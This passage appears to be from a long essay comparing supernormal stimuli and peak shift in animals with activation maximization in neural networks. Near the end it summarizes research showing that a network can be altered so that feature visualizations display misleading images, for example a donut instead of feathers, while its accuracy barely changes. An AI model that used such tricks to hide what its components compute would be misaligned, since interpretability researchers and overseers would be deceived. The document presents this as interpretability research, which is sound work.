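A preference can be open-ended in an experiment without being supernormal. Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020) studied a small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika that shelters and breeds in empty snail shells (*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*). They measured 113 wild shells, scanned one and printed replicas in seven sizes, from three standard deviations below the mean to three above it. Twenty fish chose between these sizes, usually four times each, with 20 hours per choice. Other groups chose between shells that differed only in length, opening width or amount of damage.

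The average preferred size was 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, close to the largest available. The average preferred length was 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the average preferred opening was 1.4, but the strength of the preference for opening did not differ significantly from random choice.

However, the largest replicas were hardly outside the natural range. Wild shells averaged 43.2 millimetres long with a standard deviation of 5.8, so three standard deviations above the mean is 60.6 millimetres. The longest of the 113 real shells measured 60.0. If shell lengths follow a normal distribution, about one in 740 exceeds 60.6 millimetres, and a natural shell bed contains many thousands of shells. Bose and colleagues therefore say that a formal test for supernormal preference would need even longer shells. The fish may also benefit from choosing long shells, which let them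 retreat further from predators.

Another of their results shows the limits of Staddon's argument. Virtually all of these snail shells coil to the right, so selection can hardly have penalized fish for entering left-coiled ones. Yet this lack of a penalty did not keep the response to left-coiled shells high, since 28 of the 34 fish that made a choice took a right-coiled replica. Bose and colleagues suggest that the fish avoided an unfamiliar shape, or that their behaviour has adapted to right-coiled shells.

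The fritillaries are the clearest evidence that a response keeps rising outside the normal range, because Magnus increased the flicker speed until the attraction failed. The gull results support the same claim for egg size, though fear complicates them. Both species also respond to partial cues. Male fritillaries disregarded a model's shape, and gulls incubated even prism-shaped eggs. It is plausible but unproven that selection never penalized the excessive response to giant eggs, and this alone cannot explain why the response rises. Retrieving an egg clearly loses its usual meaning when the egg is a dummy that cannot hatch. A male fritillary's approach means less to begin with, since he flies at many things that are not females.

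## Trained animals and peak shift

Every explanation of why gulls prefer giant eggs involves some guesswork about the past, because nobody recorded the mistakes that shaped their responses to eggs. With a trained animal, the experimenter controls the relevant history. If a pigeon has earned food for pecking at one colour but not another, and then pecks most at a third colour not used in training, the training is the obvious place to look for a cause.

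Animals that learn to respond to one stimulus also respond to similar ones, which psychologists call generalization. A pigeon that has earned food by pecking at a yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres will also peck at lights of nearby wavelengths, but less the further they are from 550. A plot of these responses is called a generalization gradient. After this simple training, the gradient peaks at or near the rewarded wavelength.

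In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson showed that training pigeons with a second, unrewarded light moves the peak of their responses, an effect called peak shift. His pigeons earned food for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres and nothing at a longer wavelength, which was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres depending on the group. When he tested them on a range of wavelengths, they pecked most at wavelengths shorter than 550, at around 540 when the unrewarded light had been close to 550. Ghirlanda and Enquist, who redrew his data, point out that the peak moved further the closer the unrewarded light was to 550.

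Peak shift requires the unrewarded stimulus to resemble the rewarded one. Other pigeons, which learned to peck during a 1,000-hertz tone but not during silence, responded most at 1,000 hertz. Animals can also respond most to a stimulus they were not trained on without any peak shift. When two researchers rewarded pigeons at two wavelengths 10 nanometres apart, the birds pecked slightly more at wavelengths in between, whereas the peak in Hanson's experiment lay outside the range of the training wavelengths.

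### Subtracting one curve from another

The American psychologist Kenneth Spence had published an explanation in 1937, more than twenty years before Hanson's experiment. He assumed that reward builds up a bell-shaped curve of excitation centred on the rewarded stimulus, and that the lack of reward builds up a similar curve of inhibition centred on the unrewarded one. The animal's response is the first curve minus the second. Suppose the rewarded stimulus is at 0, the unrewarded one is at −1, and inhibition is half as strong as excitation:

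r(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5 exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

At the rewarded stimulus, excitation is 1 and inhibition is 0.30, which leaves a response of 0.70. Just to the right of it, excitation has hardly changed, because the curve is flat at its top, but inhibition is falling steeply. The difference therefore rises. It stops rising where the two curves fall equally fast:

x exp(−x²/2) = 0.5 (x + 1) exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

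The solution is near x = 0.29, where the response peaks at 0.74. By x = 1 the response has dropped to 0.54. The animal therefore responds most strongly to a stimulus it has never encountered, though only about 6 per cent more strongly than to the rewarded one.

The same formula has a low point near x = −1.9, so the animal should respond even less to stimuli beyond the unrewarded one than to the unrewarded one itself. This is hard to see because pigeons barely peck in that region anyway. In 1965 Norman Guttman first rewarded pigeons at 19 wavelengths between 510 and 600 nanometres, so that they pecked at all of them. He then rewarded only one of two lights, at 550 and 560 nanometres, and the pigeons pecked least at a wavelength beyond the unrewarded light.

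*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* describes peak shift as occurring together with behavioural contrast, in which animals respond more vigorously to the rewarded stimulus once they have learned that another stimulus is not rewarded. Subtracting inhibition from excitation can only lower the response, so this extra vigour needs a separate cause.

A sharper test puts an unrewarded stimulus on each side of the rewarded one. In the worked example, adding a second unrewarded stimulus at +1 returns the peak to 0 and lowers it to 0.39. *When time matters*, a conditioning study that used this design, explains that the two inhibitory curves should cancel each other and notes that Ng and colleagues found no peak shift in people they trained this way. If Staddon's argument about gulls is right, giant pebbles beside the nest would have had a similar effect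 on the preference for giant eggs.

The result in people may have another explanation, however, because people can learn a rule such as "choose the greener one". On one account, the peak in a group's average shifts because some people follow such a rule while others respond by similarity. The rule is useless when there are unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one, so this account also predicts no shift in that case. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that peak shift emerges when something hinders the use of rules, and that psychologists still debate whether other animals learn even simple relations between stimuli.

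### Finches with painted parents

Young male zebra finches learn what a mate looks like from their parents through sexual imprinting. In *Sexual imprinting can induce sexual preferences for exaggerated parental traits*, Ten Cate, Verzijden and Etman (2006) used nail polish to colour the beaks of white zebra finches that were raising young. In some families the mother's beak was orange and the father's red, and in others the colours were reversed. Once mature, the sons met eight females with painted beaks. Some of these beaks matched the mother's or father's, while others were a purer orange or red than either parent's. The researchers measured each male's preference by how much he sang to each female.

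The males sang more to females with their mother's beak colour than to females with their father's, and most to females whose beaks exaggerated the mother's colour. Swapping the parents' colours controlled for an inborn liking for red, which would have made all the sons prefer red. The sons of orange-beaked mothers instead preferred beaks that were even more orange.

The father was an unrewarded stimulus only in a loose sense, since his sons had not courted him and failed. He was the adult that did not look like a mate. The finches therefore suggest that peak shift does not require an explicit schedule of rewards. They also suggest how a learned preference could affect evolution. If each generation of males favours females with slightly purer beak colours than their mothers had, and those females raise the next generation, the colour may become steadily more extreme. This is an inference,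 because the experiment covered only one generation.

### Overlapping patterns of receptors

Spence assumed his curves were bell-shaped. Ghirlanda and Enquist derive the shape of the gradient from the sense organs. They score a new stimulus by its overlap with the rewarded stimulus minus its overlap with the unrewarded one. This formula could explain why gulls prefer lighter eggs. For colours, it produces a limited shift.

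A colour receptor responds most to one wavelength and less to nearby wavelengths. In an imagined long row of receptors, each colour activates one receptor to 1, the two next to it to 0.6 and the two beyond those to 0.2. Calculated as for the dull and bright eggs, each colour's overlap with itself is 1.80. Its overlap with another colour is 1.44 at one step away, 0.76 at two, 0.24 at three and 0.04 at four. The table shows the scores when the rewarded colour is at 0 and the unrewarded colour is either close to it or far away.

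| Test colour | Score with the unrewarded colour at −1 | Score with the unrewarded colour at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| −1 | −0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 0.36 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The scores rank the colours but do not predict exact pecking rates. The colour at 1 ranks first when the unrewarded colour is close to the rewarded one, but the rewarded colour ranks first when the two are far apart. There is no shift without an unrewarded neighbour, because every colour activates the receptors by the same total amount and none can overlap with the rewarded colour more than that colour overlaps with itself.

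Brightness and loudness work differently, because a stronger stimulus activates the same receptors more. If s+ is the rewarded stimulus and s− the unrewarded one, a series of stimuli that runs from s− through s+ and beyond is

s(x) = x s+ + (1 − x) s−,

where x is 0 at the unrewarded stimulus and 1 at the rewarded one. Putting this into the formula for the score gives

d(s(x)) = x ‖s+ − s−‖² + a constant.

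The coefficient of x is the squared distance between the two patterns of activation, which is always positive, so the score rises with x until the receptors reach their limits. Rats fit this prediction. In one experiment, they learned to respond to noise at either 78 or 87 decibels but not at the other level. Their responses increased from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, whether the rewarded noise was louder or softer.

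Ghirlanda and Enquist use such results to argue against two older ideas. The first subtracts one bell-shaped curve from another, which cannot produce an endless rise because both curves fall to zero far from the training stimuli. Theories in which the response depends only on similarity also have difficulty explaining the results, since no stimulus is more similar to the rewarded stimulus than the rewarded stimulus itself.

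Their model also predicts how responses change when total intensity stays constant. Suppose an animal gets food when one lamp is dim and a second is bright, and nothing when the brightnesses are swapped. If the first lamp is gradually dimmed further and the second brightened by the same amount, the response should keep rising. A peak would count against the model.

Ghirlanda and Enquist's formula does not cover some existing findings. Animals trained on a tilted line show an ordinary bell-shaped gradient for tilt, yet lines at different angles all overlap in the same small region near their centre. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest applying the formula to later stages of vision, where cells combine signals from several receptors, but they admit that too little is known about those stages. Duration raises a similar difficulty. In *A step-function in pigeons' temporal generalization in the peak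 shift task*, Spetch and Cheng (1998) used signals of 2.52 and 5.67 seconds and rewarded pigeons after one but not the other. The two signals differ in duration but activate the same receptors, and the birds' responses to other durations followed a step function.

### Fine and coarse discriminations

Both subtraction and overlap can explain why Hanson's peak moved further when the unrewarded light was closer in wavelength to the rewarded one. Experiments on bees and chicks gave a different result.

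*Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (Strang and Muth, 2023) tested bumblebees on artificial flowers in six colours, labelled A to F from green to blue. In the first experiment, C contained sugar solution and F contained water. Each bee was then given four flowers of every colour, all containing water, and the researchers counted its first 20 choices. The bees visited B about as often as C, which Strang and Muth call a weak peak shift. The result is closer to what *Endless forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) calls an "area shift", in which the response gradient is skewed away from the unrewarded stimulus but its peak does not move.

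The study tested whether a treat makes animals more "optimistic" about ambiguous stimuli, so half of the bees received a drop of strong sugar solution just before the test. These bees made about 1.6 more visits than the others to D, which lies between the training colours, and about 1.5 fewer to B, though the difference for B narrowly missed statistical significance. Recent experience may therefore change an animal's gradient even when its training stays the same.

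In the second experiment, other bees learned about C alone, with no unrewarded flower. They showed no shift, as subtraction predicts, but they had learned so weakly that they did not choose C significantly more often than A or D. The third experiment made the discrimination finer by rewarding D and not F. This time the bees learned well and made about three more visits to D than to C, its neighbour on the side away from F. Moving the training colours closer together removed the shift instead of increasing it. The test could have missed a shift smaller than the step between two test colours, but Strang and Muth suggest that the harder task narrowed the curves of excitation and inhibition until they no longer overlapped.

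Domestic chicks show a similar pattern. In *Generalization of color by chickens*, Baddeley, Osorio and Jones (2007) found peak shift after both coarse and fine discrimination training, but the shift was smaller after fine training. Subtraction can reproduce this if inhibition is weak. With the half-strength inhibition of the worked example, moving the unrewarded stimulus from 0.5 to 0.25 units away reduces the shift from 0.31 to 0.21. But the animal would then respond to the unrewarded stimulus 91 per cent as strongly as to the rewarded one, so it would hardly have learned the difference. With full-strength inhibition, the same move increases the shift from 0.76 to 0.88.

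A change in the width of the curves is a better explanation. If learning a fine discrimination narrows both curves in proportion to the distance between the stimuli, the shift shrinks in proportion too. In the worked example, halving the distance and the width reduces the shift from 0.29 to about 0.15. Baddeley and colleagues similarly conclude that experience sets the scale of a "perceptual ruler". In their experiments, training chicks on a fine discrimination also affected generalization along a second colour axis, at right angles to the one that separated the training colours. Further experience quickly changed the chicks' generalization.

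Their Bayesian model treats each colour the chick has met as evidence and calculates how probable it is that a new colour goes with food. The colour of a seed or an insect varies with its pigment, its gloss and the light that falls on it. A chick that has learned to separate two very similar colours has reason to treat small differences as important, and so to be wary of a colour far from both. After a coarse discrimination, a larger difference from the rewarded colour could still be ordinary variation. The model thus gives a reason for the animal to adjust its gradient, which Spence's curves and the overlap model do not. In the overlap model, the receptors set the width of the gradient, and training does not change them. But the Bayesian account has to explain why the shift in Hanson's pigeons grew as the discrimination became finer.

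### One phenomenon or two

In *A century of generalization* (2003), Ghirlanda and Enquist reviewed research on peak shift and supernormality and found no difference in principle between them. They report that response gradients take much the same forms in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, whether the responses are inherited or learned. Their shape depends more on how the stimulus changes. If a change only rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, as a change of wavelength does, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and is not much stronger than the response to that stimulus. If the change adds stimulation, the response often keeps rising and can become considerably stronger.

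In 1999, Ghirlanda and Enquist applied the idea to ringed plovers, small shorebirds that nest on sand or gravel. In a 1937 study, plovers preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white to normal eggs, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. Ghirlanda and Enquist treated the normal egg as the positive stimulus and the brownish-grey ground as the negative one. The egg's background is lighter than the ground and its speckles are darker, so an egg that exaggerates both differences should be supernormal. They called this explanation provisional because nobody had tested other dummies. It also predicts that a plover should prefer a plain egg the colour of the ground to a dark egg with light speckles, even though the speckled one has more of an egg's usual pattern.

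This prediction is the best argument for the unified view, since it would be hard to arrive at from plovers' preferences alone. The view's weakness is the choice of negative stimulus. In his experiment, Hanson decided which light brought no food. For an inherited response, the researcher has to pick something the animal's ancestors needed to reject, and often picks it after seeing the preference. The ground around a nest is a reasonable candidate, but it is much less clear what a gull chick's ancestors needed to reject that would explain why a striped red rod is so effective.

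Similar gradients can also have different causes. Bose and colleagues point out that a supernormal preference could evolve if the benefit of choosing slightly exaggerated objects outweighs the harm of choosing greatly exaggerated ones, or if an object happens to trigger an existing bias in the senses. Lindsay and colleagues distinguish biases that arise in the sense organs, in later neural processing and in learning. Ghirlanda and Enquist's model leaves out how an animal acquired its response, though they acknowledge evidence that this can affect generalization. An animal that has learned to respond to a light, and then gets the same reward for a light and a tone together, responds less to the tone alone than an animal trained with both from the start, even though the two animals respond equally to the combination.

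The terms also differ in that a peak-shifted response is stronger than the response to the training stimulus, while a supernormal response is stronger than the response to the natural object. A male zebra finch that prefers a purer orange than that of his mother's beak has gone beyond his own experience, but other zebra finches may have beaks of that color. It therefore makes sense to keep both terms, and to call a supernormal response a peak shift only when there is independent evidence of what the animal or its ancestors had to avoid.

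### Hidden preferences in simulated females

Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* (1993) describes how Enquist and Arak used a procedure that mimicked natural selection to train small networks to prefer long tails. The preference extended to patterns the networks had not been trained on.

Biologists call such untested biases hidden preferences, because they have no effect until a male appears with a trait that triggers them. The trait can then spread quickly, as a co-developer of the theory explains in Nautilus' *The Mate Selection Trapdoor*. In Enquist and Arak's simulations, tails grew longer even when the extra length threatened the males' survival. If real females have similar biases, an ornament that lowers a male's chance of survival could evolve even if it isn't a sign of his quality.

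Critics replied in 1995 that networks with so few units and connections might differ from an animal's recognition system in important ways. They thought the networks' responses to exaggerated signals did not closely resemble peak shift or supernormality. They also suspected that a preference for symmetrical patterns in similar simulations was an artefact of how researchers had set up the models. If the networks were only responding to the number of active inputs, as Freeman suspects, their preference for long tails is weak evidence about perception.

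The critics accepted that more sophisticated networks reproduce known properties of real visual systems, and their complaint about size would not apply to the large networks that researchers now use to search for preferred images. But small networks have done better than the criticism suggests. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, report that a simple network reproduces how peak shift changes when animals learn a discrimination with almost no errors, and when they are tested without rewards. Ghirlanda (2002), in *Intensity generalisation*, adds that several simple models can match animals' gradients for intensity and other dimensions, provided they represent the stimulus realistically. How a model represents the stimulus may therefore matter more than the size of the network.

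These replies defend small networks as models of generalization, but only evidence from animals could show that the females of any particular species had a hidden preference for long tails before long tails evolved.

Experiments with trained animals support the claim that a response can keep rising outside the range the detector has met, though it rises over a shorter range for colour than for intensity. They count against the simple claim that a missing penalty is enough to shift the peak. Pigeons trained on 550 nanometres alone were never penalized for pecking at 540, yet their peak stayed close to 550. It moved only when there was an unrewarded light on the other side of 550, so the contrast between the two lights caused the shift and the absence of a penalty only allowed it. Most of these experiments varied one feature at a time, so they provide little evidence about partial cues. The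 claim that the response loses its usual meaning fails for the finches, because a male that sings to a female with an unusually orange beak is still courting a female of his own species.

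## Units in artificial networks

Enquist and Arak's simulated females had so few inputs that a researcher could uncover their hidden preferences by trying new patterns. Networks that label photographs have far too many inputs for this. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a unit's activation may depend on all of them. Researchers use activation maximization instead. They can also alter a network's connections and training, which lets them test explanations of the result that they cannot test in gulls.

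### Climbing the gradient

The search usually starts from random noise and changes the image x in many small steps:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here ∂f/∂x is the gradient of the activation f(x), with one entry for each pixel value, and η is a small number that sets the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that gradient ascent can only be expected to reach a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

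In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced a method that searches for the image that most activates a unit in a network. Without further restrictions, the search produces strange pictures. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, shows the result for the "bell pepper" unit of CaffeNet, a standard network for labelling photographs. CaffeNet labels the image a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune drew attention to such "fooling images", unrecognizable pictures that networks label with high confidence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the pictures look very different depending on how the researcher restricts the search. If the search starts from a photograph, a slight change can be enough to fool a network. In the survey's example, a network labels a slightly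 altered photograph of a school bus an ostrich.

The images look like noise because a unit adds up small contributions from many pixels. Suppose that increasing any one of the image's 150,528 numbers by 1 would change the activation by 0.01 on average, up or down. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation would then raise it by about 15. These directions can differ between neighbouring pixels, so the changes look like speckle. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, so training on photographs does little to shape a unit's response to speckle.

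### Penalties and image generators

Between 2013 and 2017, researchers made the images more recognizable by subtracting a penalty from the activation:

x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) measures how unnatural an image is, and λ sets how much that counts. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) lists the early ways to discourage unnatural images. In 2013 Karen Simonyan and colleagues penalized the overall size of the pixel values. In 2015 other groups blurred the image during the search, penalized differences between neighbouring pixels, shifted the image at random between steps, or favoured patches that resembled patches of real photographs. These methods are now obsolete, but one that Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published in 2017 remains a common standard of comparison. It describes the image as a sum of waves, which makes the speckle easier to suppress.

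Images optimized with a penalty are easier to recognize, but some of their features come from the penalty. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that using a penalty is equivalent to assuming that some images are more probable than others. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels will make the image look smooth whether or not the unit responds more strongly to smooth images.

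An image generator restricts the search more tightly. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) note in *VITAL* that this makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator. The same problem arises when researchers run the search on living neurons. A restriction can also lower but never raise the highest achievable activation, so relative activation depends on the search method as well as the unit.

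### The goldfish unit and others

The unit mentioned at the start, with a relative activation of 1.79, is in CaffeNet's output layer and detects goldfish. In *XDream*, the published version of their study, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) ran the search for 500 generations of 20 images, and the activation levelled off after about 300 generations. The optimized image reached an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best photograph in ImageNet, which shows a goldfish. Xiao and Kreiman also drew 10,000 ImageNet photographs at random, the same number of images as the search had used, and the best of these reached only 30.67. Measured against that photograph, the optimized image's relative activation would have been 2.36.

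Xiao and Kreiman repeated the search on about 100 units in each of four layers in seven networks. In nearly every layer, the optimized images activated units significantly more strongly than the best photographs did. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where the optimized images did not significantly outperform even the best of 10,000 random photographs. In their preprint, Xiao and Kreiman report that late layers in all the networks, and middle layers in most, reached higher relative activations than early and output layers. Several image generators gave the same pattern in CaffeNet.

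They do not identify the cause, but there are plausible explanations for both ends of the network. A unit in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, and a set of more than a million photographs probably contains something close to the patch it responds to most strongly. Training directly rewards an output unit, unlike units in the middle, for responding strongly to photographs of its own category, and the natural reference set includes those same photographs.

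The search may also have missed the highest possible activations in the output layer. When Xiao and Kreiman started it from photographs that already activated a unit well, the final relative activation there was higher. With one method of converting photographs for the generator, it rose by about 0.35 with each step from the worst starting photographs to the middling ones to the best. In the early layer, better starting photographs made no significant difference.

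Comparisons between layers also need caution because a ratio depends on where the scale's zero is. CaffeNet's labels depend only on the differences between output units' activations, so adding 20 to every output unit's activation would leave the labels unchanged. But it would lower the goldfish unit's relative activation from 1.79 to 1.53.

The photograph that most strongly activates CaffeNet's loudspeaker unit shows a loudspeaker, while the optimized image has features reminiscent of loudspeakers but contains no realistic object. A unit can also have more than one optimized image. Searches from different random starting points usually ended within 10 per cent of the same activation, with similar colours and shapes but different pixels. In the deeper layers, an image halfway between two such results activated the unit less than either did, which suggests that the two are separate peaks in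 activation.

### How large an excess to expect

A simple calculation shows that an optimized image should beat the best photograph even when the unit has no unusual properties. Take a linear unit, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w·x

Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap score has this form too, with w = s+ − s−, so the calculation also applies to their model of an animal that has learned to tell two stimuli apart.

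Suppose all images have the same length, meaning the same sum of squared pixel values. The activation then depends only on the angle θ between the image and the weights:

f(x) = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

The optimized image points in the same direction as w, so its cosine is 1. Now suppose that N natural images point in random directions in a space of d dimensions. Their cosines average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of N such values lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, so the best natural image has a cosine of about √(2 ln N / d). The relative activation is therefore about

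√(d / (2 ln N)).

For 1,000 dimensions and a million images, 2 ln N is 27.6 and the ratio is roughly 6. The calculation doesn't depend on training, selection or penalties, and w can be any list of numbers, so an untrained detector should show the excess too.

The formula also shows that the ratio falls slowly as the reference set grows. In 1,000 dimensions, 10,000 natural images would give a ratio of 7.4, a million would give 6.0 and a billion would give 4.9. The pattern was similar for Xiao and Kreiman's photographs, where the best activation in a random sample grew only about as fast as the logarithm of the sample's size. The formula predicts that going from 10,000 photographs to the full 1,431,167 should raise the best activation by 24 per cent. For the goldfish unit, it rose by 32 per cent. One unit and one random sample are weak evidence, but a monkey or a gull that has seen many more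 images than any experimenter can show might still not have seen anything close to the best stimulus for its cells.

Real ratios differ from the formula's predictions. The goldfish unit's ratio is 1.79, whereas the formula predicts about 73 when d is 150,528. The main reason is that neighbouring pixels tend to match, so photographs vary mostly along a small fraction of the available dimensions instead of pointing in random directions. The formula would give 1.79 for a space of fewer than a hundred dimensions. Training also lowers the ratio by turning a unit's weights towards the photographs it has to recognize. The image generator and the limited range of pixel values lower it further by keeping the search from reaching the exact direction that would maximize the unit's response. However, real units are not linear, and the layers beneath them can raise the ratio by amplifying an unusual combination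 of features.

A relative activation of 1.79 therefore depends on the photographs and the search as much as on the unit. Finding out what training contributes would require running the same search, with the same reference set, on a trained network and on a copy with random weights.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Baek, Song and colleagues ran part of this experiment in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021). They assigned random connection weights to AlexNet, of which CaffeNet is a variant, and showed the untrained networks greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. In the last layer they tested, an average of 250 units per network responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures.

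Baek and colleagues ran XDream for 100 generations on 465 such units. The resulting images drew significantly stronger responses than the face pictures or the other pictures did, as the random-direction calculation predicts. XDream's generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, so that training might have influenced the result. But a second method, which built images from light and dark blobs without a generator, also produced images that drew stronger responses than the faces did, though by a smaller margin.

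This shows that an excess can occur without training, but not whether training makes it larger or smaller. Baek and colleagues had at most a few hundred pictures of each kind, and the strongest response to so few is easier to exceed than the strongest response to 1.4 million photographs.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a well-chosen small change to the input can, with high probability, flip the sign of a random network's output. The likely reason, as with the speckle, is that many tiny contributions add up in one direction. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) argues that if a visualization works equally well on an untrained network, it reflects the network's architecture and not what the network learned.

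### Whether the images explain the unit

If an optimized image shows what a unit detects, people who study the image should be able to predict which photographs will activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used feature maps, which are groups of units that apply the same weights at every position in an image. Ten participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

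When the example images came from Olah's method, participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When the examples were photographs, they chose correctly 92 per cent of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72 per cent with Olah's method and 91 per cent with photographs. With only one example image, the scores were about 65 and 73 per cent. Experts did no better than lay people, and feature maps that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

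The test somewhat favours photographs, because participants had to make predictions about other photographs that also came from the extremes of the feature map's range. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how networks treat natural images, which is a reasonable defence if the aim is to explain a network. For the comparison with supernormal stimuli, however, the 82 per cent accuracy with optimized images matters as much as the 92 per cent with photographs, because it shows that an image outside the natural range can still carry information about ordinary responses.

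Optimized images gave people less of an advantage on a harder task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021), people predicted how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68 per cent of the time with optimized images and 60 per cent with no images, and simpler visualizations helped about as much. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that units were no easier for people to interpret in larger models, in models with more training data or in other architectures.

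The image with the highest activation is not necessarily the most informative. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes repeated searches for images that activate a face-responsive region in a model of the human cortex. The image with the highest activation did not show the clearest face.

### Responses that photographs leave unconstrained

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's optimized image can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They built a circuit around a unit that detects feathers. A small added network distinguishes photographs from images generated during the search for an optimized image, with 99.5 per cent accuracy. It switches the circuit's output to follow the feather unit for photographs and a donut unit during the search, so the optimized image shows a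 donut. Adding such circuits to the whole output layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Their other method bears more directly on supernormal responses because it exploits the gap in activation between optimized images and photographs. They added a term to each unit in one layer of the network ResNet-50. The term is zero for every natural image and takes effect only at the much higher activations that optimized images can produce. All 512 units then yielded nearly identical optimized images, while the network's accuracy did not change.

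Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a contrived network, but the manipulation proves that a network's performance on photographs does not limit how its units respond to other images. Training only on photographs would give no advantage to the original network over the altered one.

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar split in an unaltered network, Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activity produced by photographs and optimized images of the same category. In the first two-thirds of the network, an optimized image of a cat, for example, produced activity no more similar to the activity for cat photographs than to the activity for photographs of other things. The similarity increased only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain this, because photographs of objects outside the network's training categories still produced much more similar activity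 when they showed the same kind of object. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. They tested only ten categories in one network, with images from one method, so other networks or methods might produce a closer match.

They also prove that a unit's best and worst images are not enough to predict its response to other images. Within almost any type of unit, two units can share both extremes but respond so differently in between that, in the worst case, no prediction is better than guessing the midpoint. This holds even for a linear unit with more than one input. Its optimized image makes each pixel as bright or as dark as possible, depending on whether brightness raises or lowers the activation, so it doesn't show how much each pixel matters. The result is consistent with Borowski and colleagues' findings, because their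 participants could do well on the particular units they saw. The striped rod has the same limitation, since Ross-Smith had to vary its features separately to learn that the stripes mattered most.

One result in the same study comes close to testing the missing penalty. Geirhos and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, in which a program slightly alters photographs to mislead the network, and the network has to label them correctly anyway. The alterations were at most 4 brightness steps out of 255. Activations from optimized images and from photographs were closer together than in the ordinary network, and some units were activated slightly more strongly by a photograph than by the optimized image. Penalizing mistakes just outside the natural range therefore seems to reduce the excess, as the third claim predicts. However, the penalty applied to the network's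 labels, not to the activations of particular units. Adversarial training may also change units in other ways, such as making them less sensitive to small changes of any kind.

### Giving up the maximum

The most promising recent methods no longer look for the highest activation. VITAL collects photographs that activate a unit, or that belong to its category, and adjusts a new image until the distribution of activity it causes in several layers is similar to that of the photographs. Görgün and colleagues tested the images by having a separate network name the category each was meant to show. For ResNet-50, the separate network was right for 67 per cent of VITAL's images and 69 per cent of real photographs, but only 13 per cent of images from MACO, a 2023 method that does maximize activation. ResNet-50 itself gave the intended label to just 29 per cent of the MACO images. In the other cases,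 the search had raised the activation of the intended unit, but another output unit was more active.

Fifty-eight people found VITAL's images clearer than those of other methods. But VITAL needs photographs to imitate, so its images are less independent evidence of what a unit detects. The study also compared synthetic images only with one another.

Zhou and colleagues explain why the maximum is a poor guide even if the search works perfectly. In a space with many dimensions, the single most probable point can be very unlike a typical one. The most probable point of a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions is its centre, yet almost every sample lies about 32 standard deviations away from it. They propose drawing a range of images from

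q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, s(x) is its activation and β sets how strongly the activation counts. If activations across natural images followed a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, setting β to 3 would move the average to 3 and leave the spread unchanged. To approximate p(x), Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in steps.

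Zhou and colleagues tested the new method on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced the set. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO. Every method had been tuned to reach roughly the same activation as the four best photographs, so the new method's images were clearer because they looked more natural, not because of a difference in activation.

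They also criticize the use of photographs as explanations, because the few that activate a feature most may be extreme cases. But their raters did not judge photographs, so the study doesn't show whether the new images would beat them in a test like Borowski's. They acknowledge that staying close to natural images may hide unnatural ones that are important for the model. This is a serious drawback for the comparison with supernormal stimuli, which is about responses to unnatural images.

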